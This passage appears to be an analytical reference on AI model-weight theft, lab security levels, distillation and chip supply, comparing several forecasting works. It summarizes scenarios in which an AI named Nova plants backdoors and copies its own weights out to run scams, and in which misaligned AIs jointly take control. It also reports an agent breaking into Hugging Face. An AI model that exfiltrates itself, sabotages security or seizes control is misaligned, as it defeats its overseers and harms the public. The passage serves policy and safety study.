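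This is close to the American lead of about six months in *AI 2027*. The two groups roughly agree on the size of the lead but disagree about how much a few months matter. In *AI 2027*, AI research becomes so fast that a few months decide who controls the future. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it more likely that AI would gradually take over more of the work of AI research, with no single moment when it began to improve itself. Even if methods did improve very fast, they expected the effects to be slow, because companies, products and laws take years to change. On that forecast, stealing a model would gain the thief a few months in a process that takes decades.

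This defense is weaker against a thief who wants to attack something. The later essay concedes that an attacker need not wait for organizations to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that defenders can use the same tools. They pointed to fuzzers, which look for flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long been far better at finding flaws than unaided people, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained a great deal from them because they know their own systems better than an outsider does.

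That answer assumes that defenders have the tool. A state that steals an unreleased model, as China steals Agent-2, can search for flaws with a tool that hospitals, power companies and most software makers do not have. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that companies should give defenders access sooner. But a company is most likely to hold a model back when its abilities are new, which is also when a thief would gain the most from it.

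The journalist Derek Thompson made a related objection, which Narayanan and Kapoor reported and answered. Thompson thought AI was unlike earlier technologies because its abilities can surprise even its developers. If so, a stolen model could have a dangerous ability that nobody had prepared for. Narayanan and Kapoor favored general defenses partly because these work wherever a threat comes from. That is a reasonable answer for known kinds of attack, such as ransomware, but less so for new ones.

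*AI as Normal Technology* also excludes military AI, because it involves classified abilities and needs a deeper analysis of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor compared civilian AI with nuclear power, which had no arms race, rather than with nuclear weapons. But a state that goes to great lengths to steal a model may well want it for intelligence work or war, so the essay is poor evidence that theft by a state would not matter.

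It is also unclear how much rivals rely on copying to catch up quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor attributed the short gap between the leading models and public ones to open models and to easy internet access to the leading ones. That access also makes distillation possible. If Chinese companies stay close partly by collecting the answers of American models, their progress does not show how quickly they would catch up without copying.

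The Plateau, by Özcan and colleagues, describes how models might spread without spies. In one of its endings, FrontierAI trains a much more reliable agent in 2027, and other companies hire away its researchers and learn how it did so. Four months later OmniAI, an American company that publishes its models, has one about as good. It releases the weights but not the software that turns the model into an agent, and it adds safeguards against retraining the model for harmful purposes. By December a group of researchers has broken the safeguards, and criminals use the altered versions for ransomware attacks on shops, delivery networks and local governments.

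A theft halfway through this story would change little, because a state that took FrontierAI's model on the day it was finished would have it only about four months before OmniAI published an equal one. But this depends on OmniAI's decision to publish, which the company hesitates over because it fears misuse. After the attacks, the United States, the European Union and China ban the publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A state without its own leading lab could then no longer wait for new models to be published, so theft would become much more attractive. No one attempts it in the remaining year or so of the story.

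The absence of theft is harder to defend in Take-off, which has most of the conditions that make theft so important in *AI 2027*. By 2027 AI agents have tripled the pace of research at FrontierAI, which keeps its best model for internal use. The next open model it releases, at the end of the year, is already five months out of date. FrontierAI trained it largely with public methods so that it would reveal little about the company's latest work. At triple the pace, those five months equal fifteen months of research by a rival without such agents.

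Özcan and colleagues give China less reason to steal models by making its leading company, UnboundAI, nearly as good as FrontierAI and able to win users by giving its models away. An alliance with another Chinese company multiplies UnboundAI's computing power by five, and its agents speed up its research as much as FrontierAI's do. Two days after FrontierAI's open release, UnboundAI publishes models that are better at software engineering but worse at general reasoning. In early 2029 it publishes the weights of two of the three versions of Sage, its superintelligent model, because its leaders fear that American companies will otherwise become too powerful.

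But a stolen model might well have changed how the story ends. In the ending called Loss of Control, most of the world's advanced AIs are misaligned, each with different goals. To avoid destroying one another in open conflict, they negotiate and build a common successor that pursues a compromise among their goals. Because a few of them care about people, the successor sets aside an area the size of North America for humans to live in. If UnboundAI had stolen Pantheon, FrontierAI's strongest system, and built Sage from it, the two most powerful systems might have had similar goals and less reason to compromise with the others. Humanity's fate would then have depended more on whether Pantheon happened to care about people.

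### Dangers that do not depend on who leads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more, in their view, because these systems need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does most of this work, that need disappears, and so does most of people's influence.

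Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with states that live on oil revenue. Such governments depend less on taxing their citizens, so they have less need to listen to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be similar. Kulveit and colleagues write that people might stay comfortable, or even grow richer, while losing their say over the economy and the state. Alternatively, people might become unable to afford food, land and energy because AI systems could use those resources more profitably.

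Kulveit and colleagues write that this could happen "simply by individuals and institutions following their local incentives", and that it needs no single breakthrough in AI. In this kind of scenario, who holds one particular model never decides the future. If a Chinese agency copied the best American model, Chinese companies might replace their workers somewhat sooner, and American companies would go on replacing theirs.

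Narayanan and Kapoor also worry more about institutions than about a single powerful AI. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has described how smaller harms from AI could add up to a catastrophe, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that her account still relies largely on attackers such as hackers. Their own concern is "the current path of capitalism". They expect it to cause serious damage, including inequality and weaker democracies, but think it unlikely to threaten human survival.

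*Gradual Disempowerment* has good reason to leave out theft, because preventing theft would not prevent the outcome the paper describes. A country with perfectly secure labs could still automate its companies, courts and police until its government no longer needed its citizens.

However, a theft could change how fast this happens and which institutions it affects first. Competition between states is one of the forces Kulveit and colleagues describe, since a country that relies on people for defense or economic planning risks falling behind one that hands the work to AI. A theft would intensify that competition, especially in the armed forces and intelligence services, which they consider an important check on governments because soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. In Arms Race, human commanders stop planning operations in war games by mid-2028 and only approve the plans AI produces.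 In the version that ends in war, both sides have largely automated their command structures soon afterwards.

A faster transition would leave less time for the remedies that Kulveit and colleagues propose. They want governments to measure AI's share of the economy and to track the complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. They also want faster and more representative democratic processes. Much of this would take years to build. They say that success would depend on international coordination, which would be harder for governments that had just caught each other stealing models.

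A theft could also slow the spread of AI through the economy. In the other ending of Arms Race, the United States and China agree to pause some military AI, but training a model becomes hard to tell apart from ordinary commercial use, so governments impose sweeping restrictions on commercial AI. Companies would then have fewer chances to replace their staff with AI, although secret government systems would remain. The paper's argument about governments would still apply, but its argument about the economy would be much weaker.

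*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues, and notes that such accounts assume, openly or not, that AI will keep improving without interruption. A theft could lead to an interruption. In Arms Race, the United States responds to the theft with new export restrictions and a cyberattack that sets China back by a month, and one ending leads to missile strikes on data centers in both countries. A gradual account that included a theft would need to explain why no such events interrupted progress, or how an interruption would affect its argument.

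### A lead that depends on chips

Big AI describes an American lead that a thief would find hard to copy. The United States controls the supply of advanced chips, and Chinese companies cannot get enough of them, so training that takes weeks in America takes months in China. China spends heavily on its own chips but stops short of an arms race. American companies build their agents into phones, laptops and office software, and use data from their users to improve them. By mid-2027 three American companies have about 85 percent of the world market for advanced AI.

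Özcan and colleagues write that a country without its own AI agents would need talent, data, computing power and access to users, as well as a trained model. That is their best justification for leaving out theft, because a spy who copied the model would still lack the customers. Algorithmic secrets do leak in Big AI, but between American companies, as researchers move to rival firms for pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars.

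Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also emphasizes chips in his policy. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) called for strict export controls on critical hardware to reduce the danger that governments could use AI to impose totalitarian rule across the world. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Favoring chip controls does not imply a lack of concern about copying, since Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of distilling its models.

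Chip controls make it harder for a rival to train a model, but a rival that steals one doesn't need to train it. By Aschenbrenner's figures, a year of leaked methods would also cancel out the controls. An author who relies on chips to preserve the lead therefore still needs a reason to expect that the weights and secrets won't be stolen or leaked.

If China had stolen one of the three companies' models in 2027, it might have gained little on its own, because it would have had too few chips to offer the model to the whole world. But it could have published the weights, which would have undermined Silicon Blackmail, one of the two endings of Big AI.

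In that ending, the European Union tries to limit how AI companies use data for training. The three companies threaten to reduce service in Europe or leave, and the Union gives way because its businesses depend on them. Several American states then face similar threats. In this scenario, Europe's new public data centers have as much computing power as the largest American ones, but European models are 12 to 18 months behind. A published copy of an American model would have closed that gap.

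Europeans would still have lacked the software the companies had built around their models, and European governments might have refused to use a stolen model. But the companies' threat to leave would have been much less frightening. The blackmail works only because nobody else has the weights, and Özcan and colleagues never explain why the companies manage to keep them to themselves.

### The AI that copies itself out

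Diplomacy contains an event similar to a theft, in which a model tries to copy itself. In 2026 a safety-conscious American company reports that one of its models nearly managed to copy its weights to an outside server. Experts worry, but politicians mostly ignore it. In September 2027 FrontierAI releases Nova, a personal assistant with many abilities that only the labs' internal tools had before. Months earlier, while helping engineers improve the company's security, Nova had hidden several backdoors in critical systems, which FrontierAI has not discovered.

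To serve millions of users, FrontierAI runs Nova on outside cloud providers' machines, which are less secure than its own. One user keeps telling Nova to make money quickly by trading cryptocurrency. Nova finds its old backdoor and works out that it could pursue this goal more freely outside the company's control. It copies its weights to rented servers in several countries that do little about cybercrime, makes more copies of itself, and starts running scams.

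FrontierAI is slow to notice. A nonprofit that investigates digital crime recognizes Nova's writing style in several scam campaigns, and the company then works with US Cyber Command and the cloud providers to shut the copies down. By then the copies have made about $140,000. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the upper end of RAND's estimate for running a model, that would pay for about 28 billion tokens, enough to keep a modest operation going for a while but almost nothing on the scale of a leading lab.

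The incident alarms the public and many governments. The American President asks companies to pause new releases, and a summit in Washington sets up joint funding for safety research. A year later, an American company asks for a ban on models above a certain level of ability. The President and the Chinese leader then talk over a hotline they set up after Nova's escape. Neither will stop developing AI at home, but both agree to keep companies from releasing more capable models, ban large open ones and improve the security of their data centers.

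An escape suits this story better than a theft would because it doesn't require a foreign leader who believes in AGI or a spy inside the company, and it makes the AI itself the threat. A theft by China gives the United States a reason to race harder, as OpenBrain does after losing Agent-2, whereas an escape gives both countries reason to worry about their own models, and so to cooperate.

The escape is also easier to reverse than a theft, because Nova ran on rented machines whose owners were willing to switch it off. If an intelligence service had copied Nova, the weights would be in its government's data centers, where Cyber Command could not ask a provider for help. Özcan and colleagues describe the incident as a warning shot, but it is one only because the company and its partners can end it.

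The weaknesses that let Nova escape would also help spies. Nova gets out through machines that its developer guards less well than the developer's own, which is the danger Aschenbrenner saw in running valuable models on the computers that serve customers. An agency trying to steal Nova's weights would probably try those machines first, and it could also use any of Nova's backdoors that it found. By this point the US government is helping the companies protect themselves because both are worried about theft, yet no state exploits the weaknesses that Nova does.

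An AI's escape could make theft easier, and a state may even end up with a model it never tried to steal. Nova copied itself onto servers in countries that did little about cybercrime. Any of their governments, or the companies that owned the servers, could have saved a copy elsewhere that would have survived the shutdown of the running copies.

Diplomacy between the United States and China works in this scenario because no government caused the security failure that shocks the world. If China had stolen Nova, the two countries would probably not have reached their agreement. In 2029 the President's advisers disagree about whether AI or China is the greater threat to American security, and proof that China had stolen the leading model would have strengthened those who feared China most. The President would also have found it harder to trust a Chinese promise to keep powerful models locked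 up.

Theft does appear later, in the ending where dozens of countries sign a treaty on advanced AI. Companies can build models up to an agreed level of ability if they get a license and accept monitoring and inspections. In late 2032, after the countries raise the limit, a state outside the treaty launches a cyberattack on the computers that run a licensed company's models but fails to get the weights. Investigators then discover that someone has blackmailed two of the company's researchers into revealing important algorithmic secrets.

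The treaty countries temporarily suspend new licenses and tighten security. The European Union proposes keeping the main models in highly secure public data centers, where companies could use them without holding the weights. Other governments and the licensed companies object that this would slow innovation.

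## Whether companies can keep model weights from a major state

Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Hendrycks agreed that a company working alone could not keep its weights from a leading state that made them a top target. Aschenbrenner and Dean thought government help could make theft unlikely, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that anyone could keep a superpower out. By December 2026, some of these forecasts had reached their predicted dates.

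### What each work predicted

The forecast with the earliest deadline is in *Situational Awareness*, where Aschenbrenner predicted that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China by June 2026. This forecast concerns methods, so one important unpublished method reaching a Chinese lab would fulfil it, but the theft of a weights file would not. Outsiders can more easily check another of his forecasts, that American labs would be years ahead if they protected their secrets, and that the gap between their models and open ones would grow.

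For *AI 2027*, Dean predicted that the leading American company would protect its model weights at security level 2 (SL2) at the end of 2025 and SL3 at the end of 2026, and its secrets at SL2 on both dates. Dean rounded these levels down. The unrounded figures for the weights are 2.7 and 3.3, and a straight line between them crosses 3.0 in mid-2026, when OpenBrain is at SL3 in the scenario. In the same scenario, China does not steal the weights until February 2027, which implies that no leading model's weights are stolen before then.

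In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues claimed that security against a superpower would take years of extreme effort, if anyone could achieve it at all, but they gave no dates. A developer that reached SL5 after a year's work would prove them wrong.

### Security at the leading companies

Companies do not publish their RAND levels, and what they do publish mostly concerns their own standards. Thiergart, who helps lead the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, could offer only a personal estimate. In 2024 Google DeepMind rated itself at level 0 on its five-step scale, where level 3 would hold off a state like North Korea and level 4 would give some chance against the top states. In May 2025 Anthropic began applying a stricter standard, ASL-3, to its strongest model. The standard covers most attackers who might try to steal the weights, but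 not state programs that single out the company. Anthropic is thus roughly claiming SL3 and acknowledging that SL5 is some way off.

Two people who know the companies' security work have estimated how secure the companies are. Jeffrey Ladish, an early member of Anthropic's security team, now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3, able to stop most opportunistic attackers but not a moderately funded state operation. In May 2025, Thiergart thought that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind.

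Both estimates fit Dean's figures well, but neither came from an audit. Thiergart's is not fully independent of *AI 2027*, since his talk cites the scenario and addresses much the same security specialists. The case for SL3 at the end of 2026 rests mainly on the companies' own standards.

The companies have improved their security. Ladish recalled that Anthropic had two part-time security staff in 2022 and a few dozen people by early 2024, with plans to double the team. But Ladish thought commercial incentives might get a company to SL3, or perhaps SL4, and no further. Ladish roughly guessed that SL5 would take a third of an AI company's budget, which would put any company that paid for it well behind its competitors.

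Thiergart explained why AI companies cannot simply adopt the government's own security methods. Official clearances take too long, many of the key engineers are not American citizens, and few would move to a guarded site in the desert. Strict separation of teams, which is normal in secret government programs, would slow research too much. It was also unclear whether a company at SL5 could still serve customers. Aschenbrenner expected the government to supply these same measures, so his estimate of what a government project could achieve depends on AI companies accepting burdens that Thiergart thought they would refuse.

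In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, because of a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The leak exposed product code and internal plans but no weights. It would count against Dean's forecast for secrets only if it included some of the company's most valuable research methods.

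Attacks on suppliers are more worrying. Ladish described how China obtained plans for the American F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure contractors and working inward. *AISN 71 cyberattacks and datacenter moratorium bill*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reported that hackers had stolen and auctioned data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. Other attacks in the same wave planted backdoors in developers' computers, and Google linked one of the largest to North Korea. A backdoor in the right engineer's computer could be the first step toward stealing the weights, though none of these attacks is known to have gone that far.

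A company's security level can also fall while its defenses stay the same, because RAND defined its levels by the people, time and money an attacker needs, and AI reduces all three. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) concluded that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. In its cases, an activist with stolen access keys, several people seeking money and a state spy each attacked many victims. If one person with a good model can do what once took a team of ten, defenses that deserved SL3 in 2024 may deserve a lower rating now. Dean's forecast allowed for better AI hackers, but his levels still describe attackers by team size and budget, so a company could formally reach the level he forecast and still be easier to steal from than he expected.

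In 2026 AI agents also broke into systems with no spy involved. In the best-known case, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, reported that a Chinese open model had helped to contain the breach. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

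### No confirmed theft, and what that is worth

As of December 2026, no government or company had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a leading American model. People who claim it has happened have shown no evidence in public. Harris and Harris based their claim on what lab insiders told them, and thought that countries other than China had probably got in as well. Aschenbrenner quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. Nothing made public since has confirmed this.

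The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none took place. Ladish argued that victims never detect most state attacks, citing a comparison of leaked lists of NSA targets with publicly known attacks. It showed that most of the targets had never become public.

The lack of public reports of a theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose someone thought there was a 30 percent chance that a state would steal a leading model's weights by the end of 2026. Suppose also that the American government notices half of such thefts, close to the 47 percent that Dean's second poll gave for detection within a month, and that half of the thefts it notices become public. The public would then hear of a quarter of all thefts. Having heard of none, this person should lower the estimate from 30 percent to about 24 percent.

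The estimate that half of thefts go unannounced is a guess, but there are good reasons to keep a theft quiet. Announcing it would lose the company customers and might reveal how the government found out. A legal duty to report thefts would help. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, would class the unauthorized copying of a model's weights as a "Critical Safety Incident". Even a strict reporting law would cover only the thefts that companies had detected.

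Better evidence against a theft comes from what Chinese companies went to great trouble to get by other means.

### The advisory on distillation

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies said this extraction was the core of the six companies' AI development and had made their training much faster and cheaper.

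The agencies say the companies sent requests through several channels at once, including the developers' own services, cloud providers, and resellers that strip out information about who is asking. Gray-market intermediaries known as "transfer stations" hid that the requests came from China, where the American developers do not offer their models. Teams bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them. When a developer blocked one channel, software moved the requests to another. Other software checked whether the answers had got worse, in case the developer was deliberately making them worse.

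The advisory alleges that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, and that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of getting the distilled data.

Some of the advisory's details cannot be right as written. The advisory says DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, and it dates R1 to early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Those models may have helped train later versions of V3 or R1, but not the originals.

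The general accusation has more support. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, reported that in February 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed attempts to extract their models' abilities. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. All three companies compete with the accused and would gain from action against them, but they can see the requests sent to their models, so they are in a good position to know whether this happened.

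It is harder to tell how much the six companies owe to distillation. The agencies call it the core mainly because of its scale and sophistication, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it improved their models. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the research group Epoch AI for the view that two of DeepSeek's changes to model design were real innovations. Distillation cannot explain those, because it transfers a model's behavior but not its design.

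The distillers train separate models on the answers they collect and never hold the original weights, so none of this is weight theft. The companies did break the American developers' terms of use, and the agencies allege that they evaded safeguards to do it, but the advisory's executive summary does not claim that anyone took a model's weights.

Dean's main step toward SL3, restricting fast connections out of data centers, works because someone stealing weights has to move terabytes. Ten billion tokens of a model's answers, at about four characters each, come to roughly 40 gigabytes, about one percent of the four terabytes Dean gave for a leading model at the end of 2025. Those answers go out to customers as part of the ordinary service, so a company could reach SL5 for its weights and still have much of its model's ability copied.

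The agencies advised companies to watch for accounts with far more usage than expected for their subscriptions, to subtly alter answers for suspected distillers, and to share what they learn. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thought direct attacks might be simple to stop, but keeping rivals from buying other people's conversations with the models would be much harder. China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

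In these campaigns, Moonshot apparently collected answers from Claude Fable 5 through false accounts, which suggests that it did not have the model's weights. With the weights, it could have run the model on its own machines and collected as many answers as its chips allowed, and no one could have spoiled them. An intelligence service might still hold stolen weights and refuse to share them, or lack the chips to run them at scale. But the theft that Kokotajlo and colleagues describe, in which the leading Chinese company gets the model and uses it, probably had not happened by the time of the advisory.

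### Which of the works foresaw it

None of the three works expected Chinese companies to keep up by asking American models questions, though each was right about something nearby.

Aschenbrenner thought that without secret American methods China would be stuck at the data wall, the point where a lab runs out of text to train on. According to the agencies, DeepSeek used American models to generate new training data, which got it past at least part of the wall without espionage. Some distillation comes close to stealing methods. When a model writes out its reasoning step by step, a competitor can learn something about what its developer trained it to do, though this is a small part of what Aschenbrenner meant by breakthroughs.

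Kokotajlo and colleagues came closest to predicting the size of the gap. They had China about six months behind in 2026, and the scorecard puts two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, three to six months behind the leading ones. But in their story China stays that close through talented engineers and leaked secrets, and Greenblatt had criticized Dean's forecast for ignoring distillation. Anthropic blamed the small gap on distillation and the evasion of chip controls, and thought that stopping both could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. If Anthropic is right, distillation and evasion have together shortened the US lead by six months or more. But Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the models in question.

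Hendrycks and colleagues were right that rival powers would find a way to each other's best models, but their list of escalating hostile acts does not include buying a model's answers under a false name to train another model, a form of distillation. They also thought that publishing a model's weights might be worse than theft by a superpower. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so any abilities it distills from a closed American model become available to anyone, including terrorists, without anyone stealing the original weights.

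### How the predictions have held up

| Prediction | Evidence by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Key AGI secrets leak to China by June 2026 (*Situational Awareness*) | Chinese models are months behind, but no public proof ties this to a leaked method | Unproven |
| Weights at SL2 at the end of 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Thiergart had most labs finishing SL2 in May 2025 | Probably right |
| Weights at SL3 at the end of 2026 (*AI 2027*) | Company standards aim at about this level, while AI has made attackers stronger | Plausible but unconfirmed |
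| No security against a superpower without years of extreme effort (*Superintelligence Strategy*) | No leading developer has announced SL5 | Right so far, but hardly tested |

Chinese labs are not years behind American ones, though Aschenbrenner expected them to be if American labs kept their secrets. Leaks could explain this, but so could distillation and original Chinese research, and there is good public evidence for both. The scorecard grades eight of his other predictions and marks one wrong, his forecast that open models would fade. It argues that if rivals can get close to the best models within months, locking down the labs only delays them. One commenter replied that the open models are still far enough behind for the race to be worth winning. Aschenbrenner would probably agree, since he thought a lead of months could decide a war.

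Dean's forecast is the most precise and has been the most accurate so far, but the security levels it got right were fairly safe predictions. The labs were already close to SL2 when he wrote, and he expected slow progress. Its harder predictions are for later, when a government takes an active role and the company reaches SL5 by December 2027. If security advances at 65 percent of the scenario's speed, the rate Kokotajlo estimated for events in general, the SL3 that Dean expected at the end of 2026 would arrive around November 2027, and SL5 around May 2029.

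*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that keeping model weights from a major state is implausible for companies and would take years. By December 2026, 21 months after publication, this had not been disproved, partly because no one had tried. By Thiergart's account, the companies were not on track to have even the option of SL5, which the SL5 Task Force wanted to give American labs within three years of May 2025. If a lab adopted SL5 on that schedule and it worked, the paper would have been right about the time needed but wrong about the implausibility.

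## What a stolen model is worth to the state that takes it

The value of a stolen model depends mostly on how fast the thief can improve its copy, because the owner will keep improving the original. Writers who discuss this disagree about what would limit the thief's progress.

### Chips, power and adoption

In Aschenbrenner's account, China would need little more than a stolen model to compete with the US. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, describes China's likely path as "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms." Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's chips gave two to three times less performance per dollar than a comparable Nvidia chip. He thought China could afford that, because he expected the largest data centers to run short of electricity before chips. The biggest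 would need 100 gigawatts, and over the previous decade China had built roughly as much generating capacity as the whole United States has. But he left open how many chips China could make, and much of the argument depends on that number.

Kokotajlo and colleagues thought a shortage of chips would hold the thief back. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has 10 percent of the world's AI computing power and OpenBrain has 20 percent. The AI Futures Project explains these figures in *Why America Wins*, a reply to readers who thought the scenario underrated China. The group estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent. American chips are spread over many companies, and even Google, which probably had the most, had only about 15 percent of the world total. The group assumed that China would put chips amounting to 10 percent of the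 world total into one national project, so the two leading projects would be closer in computing power than the two countries.

A state that steals a model but has half as many chips as the company that built it would make slower progress, even with AI doing the research. The AI Futures Project calculated that a research staff a thousand times larger, all as good as the best human researcher, would speed up progress only 25 times, because they would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. In June 2027 of its scenario AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain uses 6 percent of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25 percent for experiments. A thief with half the chips could run as many copies on 12 percent of its computing power, but could run only about half as many experiments.

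Hendrycks and colleagues expected a nation's power to depend on both how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. Stealing a model gives a nation better AI but no more chips. They therefore suggested that superpowers compete in making chips and drones instead of trying to be the only one with capable AI, and they wanted governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. They also proposed that companies announce they had planted backdoors in their weights, whether or not they had, so that a thief could not fully trust its copy. The announcement would be cheap, though it might worry the companies' own customers.

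Narayanan and Kapoor argued that slow adoption limits a model's value, whoever has it. China's economy may need a stolen model less than most. Luong (2026) found in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, that most Chinese labs publish their weights and that their models spread quickly as a result. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. A Chinese factory that wants to automate can download a model nearly as good as the best American ones, but fitting it into the factory's work is harder.

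### A worked example

A short calculation shows how much these premises matter. It is this reference's own simplification, and none of the authors uses it. It measures the gap between the two countries in months of the leader's progress and has three inputs:

- *L* is how many months behind the thief was before the theft.
- *d* is how many months the thief needs to get the stolen model running.
- *r* is the thief's pace as a fraction of the leader's.

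Without a theft, the state starts *L* months behind the leader and loses another 1 − *r* months each month, so after *t* months the gap is *L* + (1 − *r*)*t*. With a theft, the state starts level but makes no progress for the *d* months it takes to get the model running. After *t* months it has advanced *r*(*t* − *d*) months while the leader has advanced *t*, so the gap is (1 − *r*)*t* + *rd*.

Suppose the thief is six months behind the leader when it steals the model, needs one month to get it running, and works at half the leader's pace. Six months after the theft it is 3.5 months behind, instead of the 9 months it would have been without the theft.

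The theft has saved the thief 5.5 months, or *L* − *rd* in general. This saving does not depend on *t*, so the thief gains it once and then keeps falling behind by half a month every month. After 11 months it is six months behind again. To stay within four months of the leader once its first stolen model is running, it would have to steal a new one every six months. If the thief needed a year to get the model running, the theft would save it no time, because it would have reached the same level by itself, even at half the leader's pace.

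The table keeps the same lead and delay and changes only the thief's pace.

| Thief's pace (*r*) | Gap after 6 months, with theft | Without theft | Gap after 12 months, with theft | Without theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.75 | 10.5 | 9.25 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 9 | 6.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 1.25 | Thief leads by 0.25 | 4.5 | Thief leads by 1.75 | 3 |

If the thief and the leader move at the same pace, the gap stays at *d*, which is one month here. A faster thief overtakes the leader after *rd*/(*r* − 1) months. At 1.25 times the leader's pace, this takes five months with the theft and two years without it. The theft saves nearly the same number of months in every row, but the effect of those months varies. If Aschenbrenner was right that China could build more and move faster, one theft could decide the race. If Kokotajlo and colleagues were right, China would gain some time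 from one theft but still fall behind.

### Why the gap in *AI 2027* is smaller

The lead and pace in the example match DeepCent's in *AI 2027*. The formula puts DeepCent 3.5 months behind OpenBrain six months after the theft, but in the scenario it is two months behind. With the same delay, the formula would give two months if DeepCent worked at 80 percent of OpenBrain's pace.

Part of the difference comes from secrets, which keep leaking after the model is stolen. Before the last spy is caught in August, China learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, so DeepCent does not have to work these out itself. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that Russian spies also regularly steal secrets from American companies, but Russia gains little from them because it has no major AGI project.

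The stolen model also speeds up the thief's research, which the formula leaves out because it uses the same *r* with and without the theft. Suppose DeepCent would have worked at 30 percent of OpenBrain's pace without Agent-2 and works at 50 percent with it. Without the theft, the gap after six months would have been 10.2 months instead of 9, so the theft would have saved 6.7 months. The saving would grow every month.

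The formula also assumes that the leader moves at a steady pace, but OpenBrain accelerates. It does the same amount of research in fewer months, so a rival can be fewer months behind and still have just as much research to catch up on. In mid-2026 OpenBrain's progress multiplier is about 1.5, so six months of its work equal about nine months at the old pace. Between June and August 2027 the multiplier rises from 10 to 25, so two months of its work equal at least 20 months at the old pace. By that measure DeepCent is further behind in August 2027 than before the theft.

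This matters for the decision in October, when people at OpenBrain fear that a pause would hand the lead to China. A rival working at half the leader's pace needs four months to match two months of the leader's progress. By the scenario's figures, OpenBrain could pause for two or three months and probably still be ahead, unless DeepCent sped up or stole another model. The officials in the story could not know this because they had only rough estimates of DeepCent's pace.

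### How many chips China has

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that China is much shorter of chips than Aschenbrenner expected. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of the research group's reports, estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China makes itself. It also estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the 10 percent leaves out all the smuggled chips, China's share would be about 15 percent, the figure the AI Futures Project used.

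China's own chip production is not closing the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI estimates that by then Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable memory and nine times as much computing power per gigabyte, or about 100 times as much computing power in total.

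Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia shows how far China is from outbuilding the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, 7 percent as much as Colossus 2, the largest American site. China's plentiful electricity has not made up for its shortage of chips, so on this point the evidence favors *AI 2027* over *Situational Awareness*.

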